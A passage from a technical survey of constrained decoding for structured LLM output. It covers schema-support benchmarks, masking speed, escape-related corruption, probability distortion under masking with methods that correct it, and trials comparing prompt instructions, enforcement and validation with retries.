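Preparing to match a model's tokens to a grammar can also take a long time. *Flexible and Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding* (Park, Zhou and D'Antoni, 2025) presents a method that makes this step 17.7 times faster than earlier methods, without slowing down generation.

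### Which schemas the engines can enforce

Engines support different subsets of JSON Schema, the usual language for declaring fields and types. In *JSONSchemaBench*, Geng, Cooper and colleagues (2025) collected 9,558 schemas, mostly from real software, and tested four open engines along with the services of OpenAI and Google. They counted a schema as covered if the engine accepted it and the resulting output complied with it. The table gives the share of schemas covered in four of the benchmark's collections. Kubernetes is a system for managing servers, and llama.cpp is a program for running models that has its own engine.

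| Schemas | Model alone | Guidance | llama.cpp | Outlines | XGrammar | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function calls | 90% | 96% | 95% | 95% | 93% | 89% |
| GitHub, 10–30 fields | 65% | 86% | 75% | 59% | 79% | 29% |
| Kubernetes | 56% | 91% | 76% | 57% | 7% | 21% |
| GitHub, 100–500 fields | 13% | 41% | 39% | 3% | 28% | 9% |

The open engines all ran with the same small model, Llama-3.2-1B, while OpenAI's service used its own, so the last column is not directly comparable with the others. Each schema was also tested with only one output, so an engine that doesn't enforce part of a schema can still pass if that output happens to be valid.

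Geng and colleagues looked for such gaps using the official JSON Schema test suite, which covers 45 categories of features and includes documents that an engine should block. XGrammar let through at least one invalid document in 38 categories, and Guidance did so in one. But Guidance failed to compile a schema in 25 categories, compared with three for XGrammar. Evidently, Guidance tended to refuse schemas with features it could not enforce, while XGrammar tended to accept them. Refusal is less convenient, but it shows the developer that the engine can't enforce the schema.

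These results date from January 2025, and the Guidance project itself publishes the benchmark. Newer versions of the engines may rank differently.

### How much time masking takes

In the same tests, Outlines took a median of 3.5 to 8 seconds to compile a schema, depending on the collection. XGrammar took 0.1 to 0.3 seconds, and Guidance took about 0.01 seconds or less. Guidance also made generation faster, because it inserts text without running the model wherever the schema leaves only one option. On function calls, it took 6.4 milliseconds per token, compared with 15.4 for the model alone. In the example above, it could add `ok":` as soon as the object opened.

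llguidance's documentation now gives about 50 microseconds per mask for a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens. llama.cpp's documentation adds that 99% of masks in JSONSchemaBench take no more than half a millisecond, and the slowest 20 milliseconds.

Tool calls are harder to serve quickly because an agent mixes free text with calls to many possible tools, and the list of tools can change with each request. Li, Dong and colleagues simulated 100 requests that each drew tools at random from a pool of 1,908. No complete grammar recurred, but with 500 tools per request, 95.6% of the grammars' parts did. XGrammar-2 stores the compiled parts for reuse and starts enforcing a tool's schema only when the model writes the tag that opens a call. It compiled the grammars for a set of tool calls in about 10 milliseconds, while XGrammar took more than 1,000.

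In those tests llguidance added about 250 microseconds per token in one tool-call format and more than 1,000 in another, well above the figure in its documentation. Free text with embedded calls may be harder for it to process than plain JSON. Each engine also performs best in its own developers' measurements. Still, XGrammar-2 ran within 6% of the speed of unconstrained generation, so speed is now seldom a good reason to avoid constrained decoding.

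### Legal strings with illegal contents

Inside a JSON string, the mask allows nearly every token, so this output would pass:

```
{"command": "echo \"done"}
```

The JSON is legal, but the command inside it is `echo "done`, which has an unclosed quotation mark.

The mask does enforce legal escapes, which can turn a parse failure into silent corruption. If a model writes the path `C:\src` in JSON with only one backslash, the output normally fails to parse. With a constraint, the engine blocks the `s` after the backslash, so the model has to complete a legal escape. If it adds another backslash, the path is correct. If it adds an `r`, the path contains a carriage return and the harness gets no error.

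To guarantee the inner language too, an engine would have to run a second parser inside the string. Suppose the string must itself contain a JSON object. As the model writes, the engine would undo the escaping and pass each decoded character to the inner parser:

| Outer text | What the inner parser receives |
|---|---|
| `\"` or `\u0022` | a quotation mark |
| `\\` | a backslash |
| a single `\` | nothing until the next character |
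| `"` | the end of the text |

A token would be legal only if both parsers could continue after it, and the closing quotation mark would be legal only if the inner object was complete. Each further layer would add another decoder to the chain. In theory this works at any fixed escape depth, because a finite-state machine can undo JSON's escapes, and putting one in front of a context-free grammar yields another context-free language. Engines already need a limited version of this to support JSON Schema's `pattern` keyword, which requires a string's decoded text to match a regular expression.

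Shell commands are harder to constrain. Bash, for instance, lets a command choose its own marker for the end of a block of text, and no context-free grammar can check in general that the two copies match. The engine would also have to account for every parser on the path, including any extra shell. Even then, it would guarantee only that the inner text is valid syntax. In QuoteBench's write-file task, the obvious command was valid Bash, but it ran `date` instead of writing the word to the file.

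### A legal escape that produced a null byte

An engine can also damage text by being too strict. Xiao (2026), in *OpenAI won't let you “escape” freely in JSON mode*, describes a case from Giskard, a company that tests AI systems. Its software asked OpenAI models for JSON and saved the text in a database, which sometimes refused it because it contained null bytes, characters with the code zero. JSON allows é either as itself or as the escape `\u00e9`. The word "Crédit" went wrong like this:

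```
"Cr\u00e9dit"      intended
"Cr\u0000e9dit"    received
```

Both strings are legal. The received one decodes to "Cr", a null byte and "e9dit", and it satisfies a schema that requires a string.

Xiao then asked GPT-4o, running on Microsoft's Azure service, to write accented letters as escapes. About 99.8% of 2,380 answers were correct without a constraint, but all 2,380 were wrong when the service enforced JSON. After the model wrote `\u00`, the ten most probable tokens that the service reported all led to control characters, which are invisible codes that must be escaped in JSON.

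Xiao infers that the service allows `\u` escapes only for control characters, although OpenAI has not confirmed it. If so, a model that has written `\u00` as the start of `\u00e9` cannot continue with `e9`. It can write `00`, which completes the null byte, and then add `e9` as ordinary characters. Letting the models reason first did not help, and they often stated the right code and then produced the wrong value. Two open models that Xiao ran on other software, one of them from OpenAI, made no such errors, which also points to the service's grammar as the cause.

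The tests asked for escapes explicitly, so the failure rate in ordinary use must be much lower. A model that writes é directly avoids the problem. But Python's standard JSON function escapes accented letters by default, and models tend to copy the style of the examples in their prompts. Xiao recommends writing accented letters directly in prompts and rejecting control characters after parsing.

### Unfinished output and unsupported features

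The mask ensures that the text so far could still become a legal document, but not that the model will finish one before reaching its token limit. Masking can even make unfinished output more likely. *Constrained Adaptive Rejection Sampling* (Parys, Vaidya and colleagues, 2025) points out that a masked model may keep opening brackets and never complete the output. *Correctness-Guaranteed Code Generation via Constrained Decoding* (2025) describes endless repetition under constraints such as JSON schemas, more often with smaller models. For example, a grammar that allows numbers of any length never forces a number to end.

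The guarantee also covers only the features an engine supports. In Geng and colleagues' tests, OpenAI's service accepted 89% of the function-call schemas, but only 30% of the GitHub schemas with 10 to 30 fields and 9% of those with 100 to 500. Google's Gemini accepted 86% of the function-call schemas and 8% of the smaller GitHub ones. When OpenAI's service accepted a schema, its output complied 92% to 100% of the time, depending on the collection. Both services have probably widened their support since.

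A service that accepts a schema but drops an unsupported rule doesn't guarantee that its output will follow the full schema. Dropped rules, like the token limit, could explain why many answers in Singh and colleagues' meeting tests still broke the schema with enforcement on.

### How masking distorts a model's choices

Suppose a model has to fill in a country field from a text about the United Kingdom, but the field accepts only "Britain" and "Uruguay". The model starts with the token `U` with probability 0.9 and nearly always continues to "United Kingdom". It continues to "Uruguay" only 1% of the time. It starts with `B` with probability 0.1 and writes "Britain".

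| First token | Model's probability | Valid continuations | Both together | Exact conditional probability | Probability with masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `U` | 0.9 | 1% | 0.009 | 8.3% | 90% |
| `B` | 0.1 | 100% | 0.1 | 91.7% | 10% |

Masking allows `U` because "Uruguay" begins with it, then blocks the rest of "United Kingdom", so the output is "Uruguay" nine times out of ten. This output is legal JSON and matches the schema, but its probability is too high. The exact conditional probability of `U`, calculated after discarding every invalid answer, is 0.009 / (0.009 + 0.1), or about 8%.

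To avoid this, an engine would have to weigh each token by what is likely to follow. Let *h*(*u*) be the probability that the model, writing freely after text *u*, ends up with a valid document. *Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) derives the exact rule:

*p*(*v* | *u*, valid) = *p*(*v* | *u*) × *h*(*uv*) / *h*(*u*)

In the example, *h* is 0.01 after `U`, 1 after `B` and 0.109 at the start. *Grammar-Aligned Decoding* (Park, Wang and colleagues, 2024) calls *h* the expected future grammaticality. Masking in effect replaces *h* with 1 whenever any valid continuation exists, however unlikely. Computing *h* exactly would mean adding up the probabilities of all possible continuations, which is not feasible for a large model.

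Park, Wang and colleagues demonstrated the effect with Mixtral, an open model. They asked it for a binary string that ends in 1, which it wrote correctly about 90% of the time. They then applied a grammar that accepts any five-digit binary string starting with 1, but only `00000` among those starting with 0. With masking, 30% of the outputs ended in 1, because the grammar forced the model to write four more zeros whenever it began with 0.

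Nguyen and colleagues prove a result that seems to contradict this. If the prompt and the expected format stay the same, masking never makes a permitted correct answer less probable. This holds in the country example, where "Britain" has a probability of 10% with or without the mask, although the probability of "Uruguay" rises from 0.9% to 90%. *AdapTrack* (2025) sets a stricter standard, under which any two valid outputs must keep the ratio of probabilities they have in the unconstrained model. "Britain" should then be about eleven times as likely as "Uruguay", but with masking it is only one-ninth as likely.

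The distortion is small if the model would rarely break the grammar anyway, because *h* is then close to 1 everywhere. A prompt that lists the allowed values should therefore help. This may be one reason Tenckhoff and colleagues got fewer fully correct documents when they enforced a schema without showing it to the model.

### Correcting the distortion

Sampling that keeps the exact conditional probabilities is called grammar-aligned decoding. The simplest method is rejection sampling, in which the model writes freely and the software discards invalid outputs until a valid one appears. The country field would need about nine attempts on average. Parys and colleagues note that in many structured tasks fewer than 1% of outputs are valid, which means an average of more than a hundred attempts per valid output.

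Park, Wang and colleagues' method, ASAp, begins with ordinary masking. After each output, it lowers its estimate of *h* according to how much probability the mask removed at each step. After writing "Uruguay" once, its estimate would reflect that only 1% of the continuations of `U` are valid. The estimates eventually become exact, but Parys and colleagues say that this can take thousands of samples.

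Özgü and colleagues stopped ASAp after 100 samples per grammar. By then it was closer to the exact probabilities than plain masking was on only 3 of 14 small grammars, and it took 16.6 seconds per sample, compared with 3.0 for masking. On a full SQL grammar, a single sample took about 84 minutes. In *Approximately Aligned Decoding*, Melcer, Gonugondla and colleagues (2024) accept some distortion in return for much less computation.

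CARS, the method Parys and colleagues propose, improves on rejection sampling. The model still writes freely, but at every step of an attempt the software records every token the grammar forbids there and excludes those tokens at that point in later attempts. One failed attempt at the country field would rule out "United Kingdom" and every other invalid continuation of `U`. The next attempt would be sure to succeed, and would choose between "Britain" and "Uruguay" with the right probabilities.

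On 1,034 database questions, CARS needed 1.11 attempts per question, compared with 2.06 for plain rejection sampling. Two approximate methods each used ten. One of these, from *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025), repeatedly revises an output and keeps or drops each revision according to the model's own probabilities. CARS works less well when invalid outputs have little in common, because each failure then rules out very little. When the task was writing test files for a database, no exact method got 100 valid outputs from a Qwen model within 2,000 attempts.

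Özgü and colleagues avoid repeated sampling by estimating *h* in advance. For each grammar, they sample 1,000 unconstrained outputs from the model and record which ones parse. They fit a small statistical model, called SHIM, that predicts success from the parser state, the lexer state and the next token. During generation, the engine multiplies each allowed token's probability by this prediction. The simpler full version matched or beat masking on 12 of the 14 grammars and took 2.5 seconds per sample, slightly less than masking. Results on four SQL queries were mixed.

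SHIM suits a program that uses one grammar many times, because fitting it to a grammar takes up to five minutes. An agent whose tools change with every request would need a new fit each time. *GrammarRL* (2026) moves the extra work into training, where a model learns to do well under a grammar. On two of the paper's tasks, the trained model beat methods that generate ten candidates by generating only one.

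### What validation can do instead

Schema validation cannot steer the model toward a valid document, because it checks only finished output. It can accept that output or reject it.

If the harness retries with the same prompt, this amounts to rejection sampling. Validation therefore keeps the right proportions among valid outputs, but may run out of attempts. With a limit of three, the country field would stay empty 71% of the time. Masking would fill it every time, usually with "Uruguay". Which is worse depends on the use, but the harness can detect an empty field, whereas nothing marks "Uruguay" as an error. (A harness that adds the error message to the prompt changes the model's probabilities, so the comparison with rejection sampling no longer holds exactly.)

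Rejected output can also carry information. If a model replies that the document is unreadable, a validator rejects the reply, but a person or program can still read it. A mask that allows only the schema's fields prevents the model from writing such a reply unless the schema has a place for it.

A validator checks the whole document, so it can apply rules that are awkward or impossible to put in a grammar, such as requiring an end date to fall after a start date. It can also decode a string and pass the contents to another parser. Bash, for instance, has an option that checks a command's syntax without running it. Neither validation nor constrained decoding rules out a well-formed value that is false. In Li, Dong and colleagues' tests, every tool call that a model made under XGrammar-2 matched its schema, but even the best model made the correct call only 86.4% of the time.

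Constrained decoding is easy to combine with validation. The constraints reduce the number of retries, and validation afterwards catches documents cut off by a token limit and violations of rules that the engine did not enforce.

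## Trials of prompting, constrained decoding, and validation with retry

A developer who needs structured output can describe the format in the prompt, enforce it during generation, or check the finished output and ask the model again if it fails. In most trials, enforcing the format during generation makes more outputs parse, but results differ on whether it also makes the answers worse.

### How the dispute began

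*Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam et al., 2024) reported that models solved fewer reasoning problems when they had to answer in a set format. dottxt, the company behind the Outlines engine, replied the same year that the paper's comparison between constrained and unconstrained runs was unfair. Nguyen and colleagues later reused two of the tasks and reported that the drop appeared when models reasoned inside a JSON object instead of in ordinary text.

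CRANE, a 2025 paper by Banerjee and colleagues, gave a theoretical reason to expect some loss. Because a transformer has a fixed number of layers, it has to write out intermediate steps to solve problems that need many sequential steps. Banerjee and colleagues proved that a grammar with finitely many outputs and no room for reasoning limits a model to a class of problems called TC⁰, which circuits of fixed depth can solve. They proposed alternating between free reasoning and constrained output. The proof covers only grammars that leave out the reasoning, so it doesn't show that masking harms a model that has already reasoned.

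### The prompt or the mask

Two papers from 2026 tried to separate the effect of asking for a format from the effect of enforcing it, and reached opposite conclusions.

Reddy, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs*, blame schema enforcement. They gave six models 500 competition mathematics problems, first with a plain prompt, then with a prompt that described a JSON schema, and finally with the schema enforced as well. The table adds a column from their main results, where an answer counts only if it is correct and the JSON is valid.

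| Model | Plain prompt, correct | JSON requested, correct | JSON requested, correct and valid | JSON enforced, correct and valid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 24.6% | 20.6% | 6.4% | 6.0% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 45.6% | 41.4% | 15.0% | 15.0% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 54.2% | 50.3% | 30.0% | 33.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 71.4% | 71.2% | 40.4% | 43.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 39.2% | 38.0% | 27.0% | 28.6% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 76.0% | 70.8% | 47.0% | 47.6% |

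Requesting JSON lowered scores by at most 5.2 points. Enforcing it lowered them by another 9.4 to 27.6 points if correct answers outside the format still count. But if only valid JSON counts, enforcement changed the scores by less than four points, usually upward. A strict harness would therefore have rejected many of the correct answers that enforcement seems to have eliminated. The schema also requires the solution as a list of steps, so under enforcement the models had to do all their reasoning inside JSON strings.

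In *The Format Tax*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) attribute the drop in reasoning accuracy when models must answer in a set format to the prompt. They tested six open models with 3 to 32 billion parameters and four commercial models on mathematics, science questions and logic puzzles, using JSON, XML, Markdown and LaTeX. If an output did not parse, they still searched it for an answer, so their scores measure reasoning more than formatting.

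Requesting a format lowered the open models' accuracy by 3.9 points on average, and enforcing it lowered accuracy by another 1.6. In 36 of the 39 combinations of model, task and format with a significant effect, the effect was present before enforcement. The loss may come from shorter reasoning. In 71% of the pairs that Lee and colleagues compared, the structured output was shorter than the free-form one, and answers went wrong most often where the format changed the length most.

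Results vary considerably around these averages. For mathematics in JSON, the case closest to Reddy and colleagues' test, the six open models lost about 6.6 points on average when asked for the format and another 4.3 when it was enforced. SmolLM3 3B lost 10.9 points from enforcement alone. Requesting a format and enforcing it therefore both seem to cause losses, and the size of each loss depends on the model, the task and the schema.

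The problem may also be lessening. Three of the four commercial models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano, did slightly better on average when the prompt requested a format. But enforcing a format other than JSON could still lower scores. With XML enforced, GPT-5.4 nano's mathematics score fell by 59.4 points, because it often filled the answer field with placeholders such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints."

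Verma (2026) continues the dispute in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, which has a chapter titled "The Format Tax Is the Decoder, Not the Request". Another chapter shows how much such comparisons depend on scoring. Verma used three rules to extract final numbers from the same set of Qwen3-8B answers to GSM8K, a collection of grade-school arithmetic problems. Accuracy ranged from 54.6% to 90.4% depending on the rule, a wider gap than any loss in Reddy and colleagues' table.

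### Why masking cannot hurt a permitted answer

In October 2026, Nguyen and colleagues resolved part of the dispute with a short proof. Fix the prompt and any reasoning the model has already written, and let the correct answer consist of the tokens *s*₁ to *s*ₜ. Without a mask, the model writes this answer with probability

*P*(answer) = *p*(*s*₁) × *p*(*s*₂) × … × *p*(*s*ₜ),

where each factor depends on the prompt, the reasoning and the answer tokens so far. At each step, the mask divides the probabilities of the allowed tokens by their total, *Z*. If the format permits the correct answer, the mask allows all its tokens, so

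*P*masked(answer) = *P*(answer) / (*Z*₁ × *Z*₂ × … × *Z*ₜ).

Every *Z* is above 0 and at most 1, so the division never lowers the probability, and it raises it if the mask removes any token the model might have chosen along the way. For example, if the model would give the correct answer 60% of the time and the *Z* values multiply to 0.8, masking raises the probability to 75%.

A similar argument applies when the software always picks the most probable token. If the unconstrained output is correct and the constraint permits it, each of its tokens was already the most probable one and remains so when the constraint rules out other tokens.

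The proof is compatible with the distorted sampling described earlier, because it sets a minimum probability for the correct answer but no maximum for wrong ones. Masking moves probability from invalid outputs to valid ones, and a valid but wrong answer can receive nearly all of it, as "Uruguay" did in the country example.

How well masking performs therefore depends on the baseline. It cannot do worse than a single unconstrained attempt if invalid output counts as a failure, but it can do much worse than repeated unconstrained attempts, which would usually have produced "Britain".

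### Why the proof does not cover reasoning inside JSON

The proof assumes that the reasoning stays the same, which is impossible if the format applies to the reasoning too. Suppose a model would normally solve a problem in ordinary text before writing a JSON object. If a mask requires the output to start with an opening brace, the model can't write that text first. It then chooses its answer after different reasoning, or none, which may make the correct answer much less likely.

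Nguyen and colleagues distinguish three cases. Accuracy falls to zero if a constraint blocks every line of reasoning that leads to the correct answer, and is perfect if the constraint permits only those lines. In practice, a constraint blocks some lines that lead to the correct answer and some that don't, so accuracy can rise or fall.

The required format can also unexpectedly exclude the correct answer. Models often put JSON inside a Markdown fence. A harness that removes the fence accepts such an answer, but a mask that requires the output to start with a brace blocks it. Nguyen and colleagues avoid this mismatch by counting fenced JSON as a failure unless the schema allows the fence.

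The same reasoning does apply to complete outputs if only valid ones count. With the same prompt, masking cannot lower the probability of any complete output it permits, where the output includes any reasoning. So the share of outputs that are both valid and correct should not fall, apart from random variation. The last two columns of the table above fit this, since the only decline is 0.4 points, or two problems out of 500. If enforcement substantially lowers that share in a trial, something else must have changed, such as the prompt or the set of outputs that count as valid.

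### Reasoning first and formatting afterwards

Nguyen and colleagues also compared having the model reason in a field of the JSON object with having it reason in ordinary text and then write a small object with the answer. One task was to join the last letters of four names. Enforcement for this task also required the answer to have exactly four letters.

| Model | Reasoning in JSON, free | Reasoning in JSON, enforced | Text first, free | Text first, enforced |
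|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0% | 2.0% | 53.6% | 71.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0% | 43.8% | 42.5% | 56.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 75.6% | 79.6% | 72.0% | 76.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 23.1% | 88.9% | 87.6% | 92.8% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 90.4% | 93.3% | 93.9% | 95.7% |

Enforcement helped in every row, as the proof predicts. But for Llama 3 8B, it mattered far more where the model reasoned. It scored 71.0% when it reasoned in text first and 2.0% when it reasoned inside the JSON. This difference was small for the largest model, and Qwen3-8B did slightly better when it reasoned inside the JSON.

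The four-letter rule accounts for most of the gain when text came first. Llama stayed at 53.6% when the mask enforced only the JSON format. In one case, a model correctly listed the letters a, a, d and y but then wrote "aaday", which the rule corrected to "aady". Developers can get this gain only when they know something about the answer in advance.

Reddy and colleagues use the same idea in draft-conditioned constrained decoding. The model first writes a free draft, then writes the structured answer under a constraint with the draft in its context. Because the draft already contains the solution, the model gives the required fields higher probability, so *Z* is closer to 1 and the mask changes the model's distribution less. Compared with ordinary constrained decoding, the method raised the share of correct and valid answers on GSM8K from 15.2% to 39.0% for the 1B model and from 86.4% to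 95.2% for the 14B model. Across six models and four sets of problems, the average rose from 32.9% to 43.5%. Some of the gain probably comes from the free reasoning, and the experiment doesn't separate that effect from the effect of the higher *Z*.

Lee and colleagues found similar benefits from using two calls, one to solve the problem and one to format the solution. The two-call method significantly improved results for 42 of 72 combinations of model, task and format, and worsened them for two. Hidden reasoning before a single structured answer improved results for 43 combinations but worsened them for 11. Hidden reasoning also did not restore the quality of essays and other open-ended writing in LaTeX.

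A second call roughly doubles the number of tokens. Nguyen and colleagues use fewer by letting the model reason freely until it tries to end its reply. The engine then switches on the constraint, and the model adds the JSON. This took fewer than 15 extra tokens in their tests. But when output must be structured from the first token, as with the arguments of a tool call, the harness has to leave room for reasoning before the call.

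### Valid objects with wrong contents

Constrained decoding increases valid output most in small models. In *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs*, Chavan (2026) tested five models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 14 tasks, such as reading a receipt or calling a function. Without constraints, four of the models produced output that matched the schema on 78.6% to 92.9% of tasks, and the fifth did so on every task. With either Outlines or XGrammar, all five did so on every task.

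The constraint eliminated some errors, such as when two models had written a price as the string "4.98" instead of a number, but others remained. One task required a web search and an email. Qwen3-0.6B wrote only the search call under every setting, and the schema allowed a single call. Llama 3.2 1B wrote both calls with XGrammar and got full marks, although the body of its email was "1. 2. 3. 4. 5."

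In *The Constraint Tax*, Ray (2026) found a larger problem when testing three models, each with fewer than 2 billion parameters, on 1,000 short problems in five output modes (15,000 outputs in total). The enforced schema had room for the answer but not for reasoning.

| Measure | JSON requested | JSON enforced |
|---|---|---|
| Matches the schema | 61.5% | 100.0% |
| Correct answer, in any form | 19.7% | 11.0% |
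| Correct answer in a usable object | 12.0% | 11.0% |
| Valid object, wrong answer | 49.5% | 88.9% |

As in Reddy and colleagues' results, much of the apparent loss disappears if unusable answers count as failures. But the rise in valid wrong answers still matters, because a harness will usually act on them.

Ray's most striking result, which is harder to explain, is that enforcing the schema made Qwen2.5-1.5B less accurate at turning meeting requests into calendar calls. All 200 calls matched the schema with or without enforcement, but the share that were correct fell from 91.5% with only a prompt to 48.0% with the schema enforced. Nearly all the new errors were wrong durations, such as 180 minutes for a 30-minute meeting.

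Masking by itself should not cause this drop, because the unconstrained outputs were already valid. Perhaps the engine required a field order or spacing style that the validator ignored, or had a fault. The prompt that Ray prints also doesn't list the required fields, so it is surprising that every unconstrained output matched the schema. The trial is good evidence that schema checks can miss serious errors, but weak evidence that masking caused them.

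In a smaller experiment with four models, 40.7% of answers were correct and usable when the model could reason before formatting its answer, compared with 26.8% with the answer-only schema.

### Markdown fences and LaTeX in the prompt trials

In *When Correct Isn't Usable*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) argue for better prompts instead of constrained decoding. They asked models to solve GSM8K problems and return a JSON object with a reasoning field and an answer field. The table gives the share of answers that were both correct and usable.

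| Model | Simple JSON prompt | Constraint only | Revised prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44.4% | 52.5% | 84.2% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0% | 15.3% | 87.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 74.3% | 32.8% | 85.8% |
| GPT-4o | 0% | not tested | 95.2% |

The two zeros come from Markdown fences. GPT-4o solved 95.7% of the problems, but the scoring program rejected every object because it was wrapped in a fence. A few lines of code to remove the fences would have let the program accept these answers without a new prompt or constrained decoding.

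To improve the prompts, a second model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, read the outputs and error rates and rewrote the prompt three times. Telling Gemma not to use a fence raised its validation score from zero to about 80% in one step. Five runs of this process took roughly 5,000 to 10,000 calls to the target model, which a developer only has to make once. The process also needs a capable model to do the rewriting. When the older Claude 3 Haiku rewrote the prompts, Llama's average fell to 61.0%, and the results varied widely between runs.

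The low scores for constrained decoding are less informative because Galeone and colleagues left the format instructions out of the prompt in both of their constrained settings. Lee and colleagues excluded constrained decoding without format instructions from their own trial because it produced incoherent output. More than half of Gemma's constrained outputs were exact duplicates, which also suggests that the setup worked badly.

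Galeone and colleagues also report that constrained runs took 3.6 to 8.2 times as long as unconstrained runs. In Chavan's tests, XGrammar slowed generation by less than 4% and Outlines by 9% to 13% on most models. The much larger delay that Galeone and colleagues found was probably due more to the particular service or longer outputs than to masking.

Escaping mattered again on the harder mathematics problems, because the simple prompt suggested LaTeX for answers and LaTeX commands begin with a backslash. Only 47.4% of Llama's outputs were valid JSON, and 8.5% were both valid and correct. Commands such as `\sqrt` cause a parse failure, but `\times` would be silently corrupted, like the path `C:\temp` earlier, because JSON reads `\t` as a tab. Galeone and colleagues mistakenly give `\times` as an example of a command that JSON rejects.

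The revised prompt asked for plain notation without backslashes, such as `3/4` and `sqrt(5)`, instead of telling the model to escape them. Valid output rose to 77.9%, and correct usable answers to 39.0%. In two of the five runs with Qwen, however, the revised prompt led the model to escape its backslashes twice, and almost all its answers in those runs failed.

### Schemas that services reject or models cannot finish

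Most of these trials use small schemas. *ExtractBench* (Ferguson, Pennington and colleagues, 2026) tested how well six models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic could turn 35 PDF documents into JSON under five schemas, one for each kind of document. These were leading models at the start of 2026 and are now several generations old. The researchers first put the schema in the prompt, then repeated all 210 attempts using the services' own schema enforcement.

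| Documents | Fields in schema | Nesting depth | Average length of correct output, in tokens | Valid with schema in prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sports results | 12 | 6 | 3,416 | 90% |
| Credit agreements | 13 | 3 | 883 | 67% |
| Research papers | 16 | 5 | 25,366 | 39% |
| Resumes | 31 | 4 | 3,222 | 62% |
| Company financial reports | 369 | 4 | 24,418 | 0% |

The deepest schema gave the most valid output, which supports the earlier finding that depth alone rarely breaks JSON. The two document types with the longest outputs did worst. Long lists made the research papers difficult even though their schema has only 16 fields. The figure for credit agreements is misleadingly low because all 20 failures there occurred when Anthropic's service rejected PDFs of more than 100 pages.

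Of the 103 failures, 41 were empty replies and 31 were objects with a comma after the last item, which strict JSON forbids. Enforcement should prevent the stray commas, but it lowered valid output from 51% of attempts to 37%, mainly because all the services rejected the resume schema. Those rejections accounted for 26 of the 30 lost successes. Anthropic and Google, for instance, limit how complex a schema can be.

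Models produced no valid output for the 369-field schema in any of 42 attempts, with or without enforcement. Enforcement can still help with long documents. It raised GPT-5.2's score on research papers from 6.2% to 51.0%, with no credit given for invalid output. But GPT-5's score on credit agreements fell from 86.9% to 70.0%. The Structured Output Benchmark's test of enforcement also had mixed results.

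Splitting a large schema into several smaller requests might avoid both the rejections and the very long outputs. Ferguson and colleagues suggest this as a direction for research but did not test it.

### How much a retry can recover

Retrying helps more when failures are random than when the same requests fail every time. Suppose 5% of outputs fail. If failures are independent, only about one request in 8,000 will fail three times in a row. But if four fifths of the failing requests fail every time, 4% of requests will remain unsolved however many times the harness retries.

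Several of these trials suggest that models often repeat the same error. Chavan sampled the small models' outputs three times at each of three temperatures (settings for how random the choice of tokens is) and found that the failures were stable. GPT-4o's fences appeared in every output, so repeating the same prompt would not have helped. An error message that mentioned the fences might have worked, since the revised prompt fixed the problem by forbidding them.

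*Token-Oriented Object Notation vs JSON* (Matveev, 2026) provides the most direct evidence. It compares ordinary JSON, a "JSON mode" that enforces JSON syntax but not a schema, and TOON, a format that uses indentation and table rows to save tokens. Each of 21 models attempted four tasks ten times. After a failure, the harness returned the output and the error text to the model, up to three times.

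| Task | JSON, first try | JSON, after retries | JSON mode, first try | JSON mode, after retries | TOON, first try | TOON, after retries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| List of users | 94.8% | 94.8% | 92.9% | 100% | 90.5% | 90.5% |
| Order | 81.9% | 81.9% | 78.6% | 83.3% | 74.3% | 78.6% |
| Company with departments and employees | 18.6% | 43.8% | 21.9% | 48.1% | 0% | 48.6% |
| Invoice | 90.0% | 90.0% | 87.6% | 95.2% | 0% | 52.4% |

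For ordinary JSON, retries fixed no failures in three of the four tasks. Averaged over all four, they fixed about 22% of failures in ordinary JSON, 38% in JSON mode and 45% in TOON. Retries helped most with TOON because models rarely see it in training and often needed a correction.

These rates are probably higher than a normal harness would achieve, because Matveev also retried when the values differed from a reference answer, which a working system doesn't have. A schema check would accept a valid object with a wrong value and trigger no retry, a limit of retries that Ray also notes.

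The nested company task was the hardest in every format, but nesting may not be the cause. The JSON prompts described the fields in words and did not include a schema, so a model could match every bracket and still fail by choosing a different name for a field.

Results varied widely between models. In ordinary JSON, retries raised the scores of DeepSeek-V3 and Gemma 2 2B from 75% to 100%, while Llama 3.3 70B stayed at 75%. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B failed every task even after retries and used an average of 37,705 tokens per run. Enforcing the format with JSON mode raised its score to 75% and cut its usage to 4,440 tokens.

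By contrast, Hermes-4-405B's first-try score fell from 92.5% in ordinary JSON to 35.0% in JSON mode. Retries then brought it to 100%, but total usage was 46% higher than in ordinary JSON. Matveev suggests that the constraint pushed the model toward poor choices. By the argument above, though, masking should not have changed answers that were already permitted. The model may instead have normally written something around its JSON that the harness tolerated and JSON mode blocked. The smaller Hermes model's first-try score also fell by half, so the cause may be a tendency that the two models share.

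### The methods compared

The methods can be combined, and none of them checks whether a value in a valid object is true.

| Method | What it prevents | What it misses | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Format described in the prompt | Many format errors, especially with recent models | Habits such as Markdown fences, and occasional syntax errors | A few more input tokens, and often some accuracy on reasoning tasks with open models |
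| Prompt revised after test failures | Repeated errors of a particular model | Rare errors and wrong values | Thousands of test calls, once, and a capable model to rewrite the prompt |
| Constrained decoding | Syntax errors, and schema violations that the engine supports | Wrong values, unfinished output, and schemas that the service rejects | Little time with a fast engine, but sometimes much accuracy if the model must reason inside the format |
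| Free reasoning, then constrained decoding | The same errors, and most of the accuracy loss from reasoning inside the format | Mistakes in the reasoning, and mistakes in copying the answer | About twice the tokens with two calls, or a short addition in a single call |
| Validation with retry | Use of output that fails to parse or breaks the schema | Valid objects with wrong values, and errors that the model repeats | Another call for each attempt, with a longer prompt if it includes the error, and some requests that never succeed |

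## Reports from working agents and formats that need less escaping

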